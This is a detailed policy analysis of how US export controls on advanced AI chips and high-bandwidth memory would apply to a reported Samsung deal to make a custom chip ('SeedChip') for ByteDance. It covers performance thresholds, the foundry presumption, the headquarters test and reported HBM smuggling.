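Nobody outside the project can place SeedChip on the list without its specifications, but the three die sizes assumed earlier show where the thresholds would fall. Each figure in the table is a TPP.

| Die size (assumed) | Outside both paragraphs | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | below 1,600 | 1,600 to just under 2,368 | 2,368 or more |
| 600 mm² | below 1,920 | 1,920 to just under 3,552 | 3,552 or more |
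| 800 mm² | below 2,400 | 2,400 to just under 4,736 | 4,736 or more |

With a die of 600 square millimeters, the chip would fall under 3A090.b at 240 trillion 8-bit operations per second and under 3A090.a at 444 trillion. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion on a die about a third larger.

The density test makes it harder for an efficient design to avoid the controls, because density rises when a chip gets the same performance from a smaller die. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, stays below the density threshold because Nvidia spread that performance over a very large die. If ByteDance got the same performance from 400 square millimeters, the density would be exactly 5.92 and the chip would fall under 3A090.a, like the H200.

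ByteDance would have to keep SeedChip below about 30 percent of the H200's performance density to stay out of 3A090.a, and lower still to stay out of 3A090.b. A chip meant to replace Nvidia's best would almost certainly fall under 3A090.a. ByteDance may have deliberately aimed lower, as it reportedly did with Broadcom in 2024.

The license requirements for a chip depend on which paragraph of 3A090 covers it. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the Notified Advanced Computing license exception, which BIS created for 3A090.b chips and for the more powerful chips not meant for data centers. A company using it for China notifies BIS in advance instead of applying for a license. Data-center chips in 3A090.a do not qualify. A chip below the thresholds of both paragraphs would generally not be subject to the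 EAR, since the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing covers only listed products.

Samsung couldn't rely on ByteDance's numbers alone, however. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below belongs in 3A090.a unless the foundry can show otherwise.

### Why inference is no exemption

The thresholds are the same whether a chip trains models or runs them. TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 falls under 3A090.a even if ByteDance uses it only to answer Doubao users' questions.

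BIS was thinking of training when it tightened the thresholds in 2023. But in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS says it is concerned about computing power for "training or running" advanced models. An exemption for inference would also be hard to enforce, because many chips can do both training and inference, and BIS can't see what a chip is doing once it is in a Chinese data center.

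Inference chips often work with shorter numbers than training chips do, which lets them perform more operations per second. Using shorter numbers doesn't lower their TPP. A chip that does 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 3,200, and so does one that does 800 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

Still, the thresholds probably hurt inference less than training. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the processor has to read much of the model from memory. Memory speed is therefore often the limit, and TPP doesn't measure it. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's TPP but more than 80 percent of its memory bandwidth (about 4 terabytes per second against 4.8), which is why Chinese companies wanted it for inference. ByteDance could in theory build a similar chip that stayed below the thresholds in both paragraphs, but it would need fast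 memory, and 3A090.c controls HBM.

The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app, from the new limits on remote access to data centers. This matters to ByteDance, but the exemption applies to computing power that the company rents. It wouldn't allow Samsung to ship a controlled chip, even one used only to rank videos.

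### The headquarters test

A license requirement that covered only shipments to China would be easy to get around. Samsung could send SeedChips to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, and ByteDance could run them there for users anywhere.

BIS closed this route in November 2023. Since then, a seller has needed a license for advanced AI chips bound for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). The rule applies wherever the buyer's data center is. BIS gave the example of a cloud or data server provider that is headquartered in China but operates elsewhere, which would fairly describe ByteDance's cloud business outside China.

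The test then nearly disappeared in a larger reform. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world, with exceptions for low-risk customers. These chips no longer needed a separate test for Chinese subsidiaries, so BIS moved them from the section containing that test to the new worldwide requirement. The less powerful 3A090.b chips stayed in the old section.

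Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, but it did not remove the text from the regulations.

This left the headquarters test for the most powerful chips only as part of a requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. On a literal reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy a 3A090.b chip but could buy a much faster 3A090.a chip without one. BIS can't have intended that. The better reading is that BIS had waived only what the AI Diffusion Rule added and that the older test survived, but an exporter who wanted to sell could argue for the literal one. Some Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas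 subsidiaries in this period without the required licenses, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026).

The waiver's legal status was uncertain. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, 2026, GAO found that the announced non-enforcement policy was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. They expected the decision to have little practical effect because GAO can't make BIS enforce anything.

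On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the license requirement still applies to 3A090.a chips for companies with a Chinese parent, in every destination outside the United States. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers computers and other products containing such chips.

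On this view, anyone who had shipped such chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a license during the past year had broken the law. The guidance directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. It also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that it doesn't define "bona fide." In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and described the headquarters requirement as already in force.

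### ByteDance and its subsidiaries

ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, so the test covers the company and any subsidiary of which it is the ultimate parent, in Singapore or anywhere else. The group's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but registration alone wouldn't exempt the group because the test depends on where the headquarters is.

Selling through a middleman wouldn't avoid the foreign direct product rule either, because the rule applies when a Chinese-headquartered company is a party to any transaction involving the chip, whether as purchaser, recipient or end user. If Samsung sold SeedChips to a Taiwanese server maker, which then installed the finished servers in a rented hall in Malaysia for ByteDance, ByteDance would still be the end user. Samsung would know this because ByteDance had designed the chip.

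How the headquarters requirement applies to TikTok's US business is less clear, because ByteDance is a minority owner and may not be its ultimate parent. The requirement also applies only outside the United States. But ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for its own AI services, and ordering them for a separately owned American company would be a different deal.

The February talks took place in the middle of the year when the license rules were in doubt. The doubt did not extend to chips bound for data centers in China, which had needed a license throughout. ByteDance could at most have hoped to use the gap in the rules for its data centers abroad. BIS had probably closed that gap by the time Samsung could have produced SeedChip in quantity, because fabrication takes about three months and the guidance came less than four months after the talks became public.

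### The Entity List

BIS also restricts exports to specific companies, which it names on its Entity List. The list includes Huawei, and in October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese companies and affiliates involved in developing advanced AI chips. ByteDance does not appear to be on it.

BIS applies a stricter version of the foreign direct product rule, known as footnote 4, to those 13 companies. This version has no performance threshold and can cover any product made with the relevant US technology or equipment if a listed company is a party to the transaction. If BIS added ByteDance to that group, Samsung would need a license to make even a slow chip for it or to sell it ordinary server memory.

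BIS has also written a rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It has suspended that rule until January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). No listed firm is known to own half of ByteDance, so the rule would matter mainly for other companies in the supply chain, such as a Chinese server maker that received the chips.

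As long as ByteDance stays off the list, whether Samsung needs a license depends on what the chip can do. Samsung could ship a SeedChip to Beijing without a license if it could prove that the chip's performance fell below the thresholds in both paragraphs.

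## The presumption a foundry must overcome

In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had bought about $500 million worth of wafers, supposedly for its own products, and diverted them to Huawei. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), gave this account in a letter to BIS on August 6, 2026. The letter describes Sophgo as a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024.

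As of that letter, TSMC faced a potential $1 billion penalty and had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. No settlement appears to have been announced. US law generally caps the civil penalty for a large export violation at twice the transaction's value, and $1 billion is twice the value of the wafers. By the same measure, Samsung could owe up to about $260 million if it unlawfully shipped 350,000 SeedChips, counting only the logic wafers at the price assumed earlier.

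Sophgo's order got through because a foundry could still largely take a customer's word for what a chip would do. In October 2023, BIS had given foundries a list of red flags, including a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. A foundry that saw a red flag had to ask more questions, and go to BIS if the answers didn't resolve the concern.

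BIS later explained why this red flag had not been enough. Some chips exceed the 3A090 thresholds with fewer than 50 billion transistors, so the red flag did not cover them. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. Some contracts kept foundries from examining the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from that file anyway.

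BIS therefore wanted measures that were harder to lie about. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with whoever packages the chip.

### The burden of proof

The foundry presumption of January 2025 applies when a foundry or packaging company wants to export, reexport or transfer a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. The company must treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-center chip, and get a license where one is required, unless it overcomes the presumption in one of a few set ways. Companies had to comply from January 31, 2025.

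The presumption covers far more than AI chips. Samsung's driving chips for Nio fall under it, as would a phone processor for a Chinese brand. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade specialist, points out that BIS could refuse to let a foundry export a chip well below the performance thresholds just because nobody BIS accepts could vouch for the chip.

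BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 more license applications a year. Most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in the United States, Taiwan and allied countries, and BIS had given those designers an easy way to satisfy the rule.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. A server maker that buys finished processors can classify them by their actual performance. But that wouldn't help Samsung, because the presumption would apply to it before any server maker received a SeedChip.

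### Three ways out

The exact conditions are in Note 1 to entry 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security's corrected text of February 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives three ways to overcome the presumption.

**An approved or authorized designer** can vouch for the chip. The January 2025 list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom and Tesla. BIS had not vetted authorized designers, but they had to be headquartered in Taiwan or a country on either of two BIS lists of partner countries, and they could not be located in China or have a Chinese parent. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passed on to BIS every quarter.

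The form for these reports shows that BIS was looking for shell companies. In it, BIS asks whether the designer lacks a website, whether its phone number and address are in different countries, and whether it is paying more than the market price. The foundry has to look further into any "yes" before going ahead.

BIS had planned to tighten this route on April 13, 2026. After that date, a designer would count as authorized only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days. A few days before the deadline, BIS postponed the change to December 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

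Besides having approved status, the designer must supply a data sheet or statement giving the chip's TPP and performance density and showing that it is not a 3A090.a chip. BIS's summary at the front of the January rule omits this condition, so it reads as if any chip from an approved designer would pass.

A foundry that packages the die itself, outside China and the other countries in Group D:5, can vouch for the number of transistors in the finished package without being on a list.

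**Packaging by an approved company.** An outside packaging company can make the same statement if BIS has approved it. The January 2025 list had 24 companies, including Samsung, TSMC, Intel and the large Taiwanese packager ASE.

Both packaging routes have the same transistor limits.

| Year the shipment is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
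| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | not stated, presumably below 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

Note 1 gives a limit for shipments completed "in 2027" and another for "2029 or thereafter", but none for 2028. BIS is very unlikely to have meant the limit to rise, fall and rise again, so the 2027 limit of 35 billion transistors presumably carries over to 2028. Another paragraph of the note appears to be worded backwards. Read literally, it means foundries would have to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are controlled, which would contradict both packaging routes. BIS's explanation of the January rule uses "exceeding" there.

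For a shipment in 2026, the transistor limit was the same with or without HBM, so a package with 31 billion transistors and no HBM exceeded it. Summaries of the rule sometimes wrongly suggest that it covered only chips with HBM.

### Counting transistors

The foundry counts the transistors on every advanced logic die in the package toward the limit, so ByteDance could not get around it by splitting SeedChip into four small dies in one package.

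The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the transistor density of the process, the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter. This usually overestimates the count, because no real design is packed that tightly everywhere. If the result is close to the limit, the foundry can use standard software to estimate the count from the final layout file.

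HBM4 could complicate the transistor count because, on a literal reading of the definition, it includes Samsung's 4-nanometer base dies. At the density of that process, a base die of 100 square millimeters would add as many as 13.7 billion transistors, so two stacks would use most of the allowance. Older generations of HBM have base dies made on memory processes, and those dies probably don't count.

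### Samsung and ByteDance in February 2026

ByteDance could not vouch for its own chip because companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent could be neither approved nor authorized. Having a subsidiary in Singapore design SeedChip would therefore not have helped. BIS excluded such companies out of concern that they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information to get restricted chips.

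If Broadcom was still designing a chip with ByteDance, as Shaik believed, Samsung might have argued that the designer was an approved company. The January rule defines "front-end fabricator" and several other terms but not "designer". The argument would be weak if ByteDance had decided what the chip should do and Broadcom had only helped with the layout. Broadcom would also have had to state that the chip was not a 3A090.a chip.

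That left packaging. CSIS gave Chinese designers the same advice in general terms, which was to move to approved packaging companies from other countries, because no Chinese packaging company was on the approved list either.

Samsung could use either packaging route, since it was the foundry and was also on the list. The listing added little for SeedChip, because a foundry that packages its own dies doesn't need to be listed. It would have mattered if ByteDance had used another foundry and hired Samsung only to package the dies.

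The packaging location mattered too. Foundries such as TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping orders that went through packaging plants in China, even plants belonging to approved companies. Samsung would have been safest packaging SeedChip in South Korea.

Without a license, Samsung could hardly have made SeedChip for ByteDance unless a company that met BIS's terms packaged the chip. ByteDance could not have bought bare dies and had a Chinese company package them. The rule had no exemption for prototypes, so these limits also applied to the samples ByteDance wanted by the end of March.

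Samsung was a convenient supplier because it could fabricate the die, package it, count the transistors and sign the statement without relying on another company. TSMC could do the same, so the rule gave Samsung no advantage over its main rival. The rule also left Samsung responsible if the statement was wrong.

### How powerful the chip could be

A low transistor count removes only the presumption, so Samsung would still need a license to ship SeedChip to ByteDance if the chip's actual performance exceeded the thresholds in 3A090.

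BIS regards an advanced AI chip with a transistor count below the limit as very unlikely. The arithmetic is less reassuring. Published estimates put Samsung's 4-nanometer process at about 137 million transistors per square millimeter, so the largest die that stays within the limit is

30,000 million ÷ 137 million = 219 square millimeters

A 219-square-millimeter die with the same performance density as Nvidia's H200 would have a TPP of about 4,250. It would pass the transistor test, but its performance density would still be far above the 3A090.a threshold of 5.92.

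To stay out of 3A090.a, a die of that size needs a TPP below 1,600. At 1,600, its performance density would already be too high:

1,600 ÷ 219 = 7.3

A TPP of 1,600 is 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a tenth of the H200's computing power and two-thirds of the H20's. At that level, a chip with such a small die would go straight from uncontrolled to 3A090.a, skipping 3A090.b, because a chip needs at least 270 square millimeters to reach a TPP of 1,600 without crossing the 3A090.a density threshold.

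An older process fits fewer transistors into the same area, so the die can be larger. The table uses published density estimates for three Samsung processes.

| Process | Transistors per mm² | Largest die under 30 billion | Outside 3A090.a if TPP is below | Outside both paragraphs if TPP is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 137 million | 219 mm² | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 nm | 127 million | 236 mm² | 1,600 | 1,600 |
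| 8 nm | 61 million | 492 mm² | 2,910 | 1,600 |

A larger die lowers the performance density, as with the H20, but makes it harder to stay under the transistor limit, because on a modern process it soon reaches 30 billion transistors. Nvidia could build the H20 on a die with about 80 billion because Nvidia is an approved designer and can vouch for the chip's performance. ByteDance couldn't do the same without a license. At 4 or 5 nanometers, even a 400-square-millimeter die, the smallest of the three sizes assumed earlier, would have well over 30 billion transistors.

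At 8 nanometers, the die is larger, so some chips could fall under 3A090.b. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,910 would in principle need a license for China, but Samsung might be able to use the Notified Advanced Computing exception and give BIS advance notice instead. ByteDance might therefore have been able to get a more powerful chip without a license if Samsung made it on its older process rather than a newer one.

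A chip like that is feasible. Samsung made the main die of Nvidia's A40, a data-center processor from 2020, on an 8-nanometer process. The die has 28.3 billion transistors on 628 square millimeters. Its TPP is about 2,395 and its performance density is 3.8, which puts it in 3A090.b.

The A40 also shows how much the counting method matters. Multiplying its area by the density of the process gives about 38 billion transistors, which is over the limit, but its actual count is under it. If Samsung counted from the layout and SeedChip was packed as loosely as the A40, the largest die at 8 nanometers would grow to about 666 square millimeters, and the chip could have a TPP of up to about 2,130 and stay outside both paragraphs. The method matters less at 4 nanometers. At the H200's actual density of about 98 million transistors per square millimeter, the largest die would be 305 square millimeters.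 The 3A090.a limit would rise to a TPP of about 1,800, but 3A090.b would apply from 1,600.

The higher limits for packages without HBM wouldn't change much either. At 137 million transistors per square millimeter, 35 billion transistors fill about 255 square millimeters and 40 billion fill about 292. The most powerful chip outside both paragraphs would have a TPP just below 1,600, even in 2029.

These limits affect how much the deal could be worth to ByteDance. If SeedChip were a 4- or 5-nanometer chip just below the thresholds, ByteDance would have to buy, power and connect about ten of them to match the computing power of one H200. The 100,000 chips planned for 2026 would match about 10,000 H200s, and the 350,000 in the larger plan would match about 35,000. This comparison probably understates SeedChip's value for inference, which often depends more on memory speed.

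### What the chip industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue. In its March 2025 comments to BIS, it accepted the need for export controls but argued that the rule covered many harmless chips.

Its main request was an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. This is reasonable for a single chip, because 10 billion transistors fill only about 73 square millimeters at Samsung's 4-nanometer density. Even if a die of that size were as efficient as the H200, its TPP would be around 1,400, too low for 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

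But BIS has good reason to worry about packaging, because four such dies in one package would have a TPP of about 5,700. The association anticipated this and suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or equivalent features such as die-to-die connections. That seems a reasonable compromise, although BIS would have to define these connections and foundries would have to check their customers' designs for them.

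The association also wanted an exemption for "multi-project wafers", on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Foundries usually ship these as bare dies or whole wafers, and each design gets only a few hundred dies. As a fallback, the association proposed limiting the exemption to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer per run. ByteDance might have benefited from such an exemption in early 2026, when it was waiting for samples. A few hundred chips would have been too few to run Doubao but enough to test whether the design worked.

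Another objection was that a foundry needs an approved packaging company's statement about the finished package before shipping the wafer there. At that point, the packaging company can only describe the package it plans to make. Samsung would avoid this problem by packaging SeedChip itself.

It was also unclear how to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing. Designers add them to keep the surface of the chip even during manufacturing. The association asked BIS to leave them out. BIS's instructions for counting from the layout cover "both active and passive" transistors, which could well include dummies. Counting them could put a chip designed to have just under 30 billion transistors over the limit.

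### Whether the rule was still in force

BIS issued the foundry presumption separately from the AI Diffusion Rule, but only the AI Diffusion Rule required a license worldwide for chips presumed to be in 3A090.a. BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025. A foundry could therefore argue that it still had to presume a chip was in 3A090.a, but that the presumption no longer triggered a license requirement outside China and certain other countries.

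Moolenaar raised this problem in the August 2026 letter. The House Select Committee on China worried that foundries might start sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. But Moolenaar feared that a company could use the uncertainty as a defense if BIS took action against it.

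Moolenaar suggested two solutions. BIS could issue guidance confirming that the license requirement still applied to foundries, as it had done in May for companies with Chinese parents. Or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. Moolenaar also asked BIS to brief the committee's staff by the end of August and to say whether it had found any chips diverted because a foundry had ignored the rule.

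BIS probably never meant to drop the foundry rule. In April 2026, 11 months after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it was still extending the deadline for designers to apply for approval, which would have had little point if it had abandoned the foundry rule. But BIS's intent doesn't settle whether it could punish a foundry for ignoring a license requirement that it had publicly promised not to enforce.

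The history confused even people who followed it closely. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), says the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, although the rule was still formally part of the regulations when the release came out. Morrison Foerster also described a "lack of clarity" about which parts remained valid.

The doubt made little difference to SeedChip if the chips were going to China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the foundry rule in February 2025, it noted that the older license requirement for 3A090.a chips bound for China and certain other countries remained in effect even where the foundry presumption did not apply. BIS had also never said it would stop enforcing the foundry rule, which contained the presumption, so Samsung would have been unwise to skip the transistor count even for a weaker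 chip.

The Sophgo case is an awkward example of the gap Moolenaar described, because Sophgo was a Chinese company and its orders would have faced the requirement for China. A better example would be a designer outside China with hidden Chinese backers.

BIS ended most of the uncertainty in November 2026, when it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the foundry presumption but narrowed the packaging routes that Chinese designers like ByteDance depended on.

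## The limits on supplying memory

Supplying the memory for the deal could be simple for Samsung or close to impossible, depending on the type of memory and how Samsung ships it. Since the end of 2024, companies have needed a US license to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China by itself. HBM inside a finished processor falls under the rules for that processor. The HBM control doesn't apply to ordinary server memory.

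### Why memory limits the speed of inference

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the processor reads the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory for each one. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, therefore caps the speed of a single request:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

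Take a model with 20 billion weights of 8 bits, or one byte, each. The processor reads 20 gigabytes (GB) per token. Nvidia's H200 can read 4,800 GB per second:

4,800 ÷ 20 = 240 tokens per second

The much weaker H20, at about 4,000 GB per second, still reaches 200.

Most of a chip's computing power sits idle when it serves one user. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 40 billion operations. At 1,979 trillion operations per second, the H200 could compute about 49,000 tokens per second, about 200 times the rate its memory can support for a single request.

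Operators use the idle computing power by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that one read of the weights serves them all. On these figures, an H200 could batch about 200 requests before computing power became the limit. A SeedChip with the same bandwidth but only 200 trillion operations per second, roughly the most it could have at 4 or 5 nanometers without falling under 3A090, could batch about 21. ByteDance runs a very popular chatbot and would have plenty of requests to batch, so a weak chip with fast memory would suit it less well than the single-request figure suggests.

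Long conversations shift the limit back toward memory, because the processor keeps a record of each conversation and has to read it for every new token. Users can't share that record as they share the model's weights.

The formula simplifies in other ways too. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those count in the formula, although the whole model must still fit in memory. In some systems, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one read of its weights, which can push the speed above the cap.

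### The December 2024 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added the control list's entry for HBM, 3A090.c. The bureau published the rule on December 5, 2024, and companies had to comply with the HBM part from December 31.

BIS reasoned that almost every advanced chip for AI data centers uses HBM and that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM. Cutting off that supply would therefore slow Chinese companies that were trying to replace Nvidia.

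The entry uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth, in GB per second ÷ area of the stack or package, in square millimeters

The BIS export control covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard. If the limit were on bandwidth alone, a designer could avoid it by using more, smaller stacks.

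An HBM3E stack, the generation that earned most HBM revenue in 2026, delivers about 1,200 GB per second. If it covers 110 square millimeters, its density is

1,200 ÷ 110 = 10.9

The table repeats this for other generations, using typical bandwidths and the same assumed area.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Density at 110 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 2.3 |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 4.2 |
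| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 7.4 |
| HBM3E | 1,200 GB/s | 10.9 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 18.6 |

BIS stated in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted that the stack areas BIS used in its calculation were unknown. This uncertainty hardly affects the result for newer memory, because an HBM3E stack would have to cover more than 600 square millimeters to escape the control. Even the HBM2 stack in the table would have to cover more than 128 square millimeters.

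### How the control reaches Samsung's factories

BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to 3A090.c, the entry that covers HBM. The HBM that Samsung makes in Korea therefore falls under US law on the same grounds as a SeedChip would. In discussing a different control in the December 2024 rule, BIS wrote that it could presume that at least one qualifying US tool is used to make any integrated circuit.

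According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the license requirement covers shipments to China and to Chinese companies abroad, which are identified by a headquarters test like the one for AI processors.

BIS's policy on license applications depends on who owns the recipient. It presumes approval for a plant in China that belongs to, say, an American company, and denial for a Chinese company like ByteDance. The Notified Advanced Computing exception, which can cover 3A090.b processors, isn't available for HBM either, because BIS was concerned that buyers might divert the memory into more powerful products.

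### HBM stacks on their own

If ByteDance wanted to buy stacks from Samsung and have another company package them, Samsung would need either a license, which BIS would probably refuse, or a license exception. BIS wrote an exception for this purpose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out who can use it and for which stacks. The main conditions are:

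- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country and must not have a Chinese parent. South Korea is on the list, so Samsung qualifies.
- The HBM must have a density below 3.3.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the HBM directly from the seller, without a distributor in between.
- The seller must ship the HBM straight to the packaging site, which can't be a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips.
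- The finished package must generally stay below the 3A090 thresholds.

A packaging company from the United States or a partner country also has to confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the result to the designer. Any other packaging company has to return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the HBM units inside them. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the seller has to resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to those companies. If it can't, it has to report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

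ByteDance could be the buyer under this exception. This contrasts oddly with the foundry presumption, under which BIS won't accept a Chinese designer's word about its own chip.

However, the density limit makes the exception much less useful. If a stack measures 110 square millimeters, only HBM2 passes, a generation from the 2010s. Some HBM2 may fail too, because a faster version supplies 307 GB per second from a 92-square-millimeter stack, a density of 3.34 GB per second per square millimeter. Four of the slower HBM2 stacks would give SeedChip 1,024 GB per second, or 51 tokens per second on the 20-billion-weight model, about a fifth of the H200's speed.

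The exception also covers only the memory, so under the foundry presumption Samsung would still need a license to send the logic die to a Chinese packaging company.

BIS also issued a temporary general license that allows some HBM into China for manufacturing until December 31, 2026. BIS had products such as consumer electronics in mind. If the HBM is used in a controlled AI chip, the chip must go to a user outside China with no Chinese parent company, which rules out ByteDance.

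### Ordinary memory

The entry doesn't cover DDR memory in servers, LPDDR in phones or GDDR in graphics cards, because their bandwidth density is far below the threshold of 2 GB per second per square millimeter. BIS set that threshold to separate HBM from general-purpose DRAM. A chip of GDDR7, the fastest of these types, delivers up to about 128 GB per second from a package of 168 square millimeters, which is a density of 0.8.

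Samsung could therefore sell ByteDance ordinary memory on commercial terms, without a license under 3A090.c, as long as ByteDance stayed off the Entity List. If the "memory chip supplies" in the February report meant server DRAM, this was legally the easiest part of the deal, though the memory would have been hard to find during the shortage.

ByteDance could also design SeedChip around ordinary memory, but the chip would be considerably slower. The table assumes the same 20 GB model.

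| Memory (assumed) | Total bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second, one request |
|---|---|---|
| Four HBM3E stacks | 4,800 GB/s | 240 |
| Twelve GDDR7 chips | 1,536 GB/s | 77 |
| Twelve DDR5 server modules | 614 GB/s | 31 |
| Eight LPDDR5X packages | 546 GB/s | 27 |

People read at perhaps five to ten tokens per second, so even the slowest of these would be fast enough for a chatbot using a model this small. A model five times as large would run at a fifth of the speed and need more than the 24 GB that 12 GDDR7 chips typically hold. Models that "reason" at length before answering also produce many tokens that the user never reads, so the user would wait much longer for an answer at 27 tokens per second than at 240.

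GDDR7 looks like the best permitted memory type for SeedChip. It would give the chip more bandwidth than four HBM2 stacks, without the paperwork the exception requires.

### HBM inside the finished chip

ByteDance's most attractive option would be for Samsung to mount its own HBM next to the SeedChip die in South Korea and ship the finished package. A technical note to 3A090.c excludes packages that combine HBM and logic if their "dominant function" is processing. BIS then classifies the whole package by the processor's total processing performance and performance density. HBM attached to a die that only controls the memory is still classified as HBM.

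If SeedChip's performance were below the thresholds in both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, the HBM would add no license requirement, whatever its generation. Under the foundry rules that applied until November 2026, Samsung would also have had to keep the package below 30 billion transistors. A somewhat more powerful chip in 3A090.b could still use the Notified Advanced Computing exception with HBM in the package, although separate HBM stacks can't.

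A SeedChip with a TPP just under 1,600 and four HBM3E stacks would match the H200's 240 tokens per second for a single request, with about a tenth of its computing power. Four stacks might fit around the largest 4-nanometer die under the transistor limit. At 219 square millimeters, that die could be 22 millimeters long and about 10 wide, with room for two stacks along each long side. But the memory connections would take up a good part of such a small die and leave less space for computing.

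The Bureau of Industry and Security described HBM in the same rule as critical to both training and inference, but judged that once HBM was inside a processor, the limits on processors were sufficient. A SeedChip with the H20's bandwidth could still face an individual license requirement, as the H20 did.

The wording of the contract could matter too, because a license is also required when a company knows that HBM outside China is destined for a company headquartered in China. If ByteDance bought the stacks in its own name and had Samsung's memory business deliver them to Samsung's packaging line, BIS might regard that as a sale of HBM to ByteDance. Samsung would be safer using its own stacks and selling ByteDance only the finished processors.

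### Diversion inside permitted products

A finished package is harder for regulators to control than its classification suggests. BIS classifies it by computing performance, but a buyer may want only the HBM, which can be worth far more than the processor.

Smugglers have exploited this, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026. It reported that HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix was reaching China inside packages with very weak processors, which qualified for export as ordinary chips. It also reported that buyers wanted the memory for AI chips. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on memory from the two Korean companies, and asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves.

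Samsung and SK Hynix both responded that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The published accounts don't show that Samsung knew where the memory would end up. The scale is also unclear. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that the story relies heavily on anonymous dealers and includes no shipment volumes or seizures.

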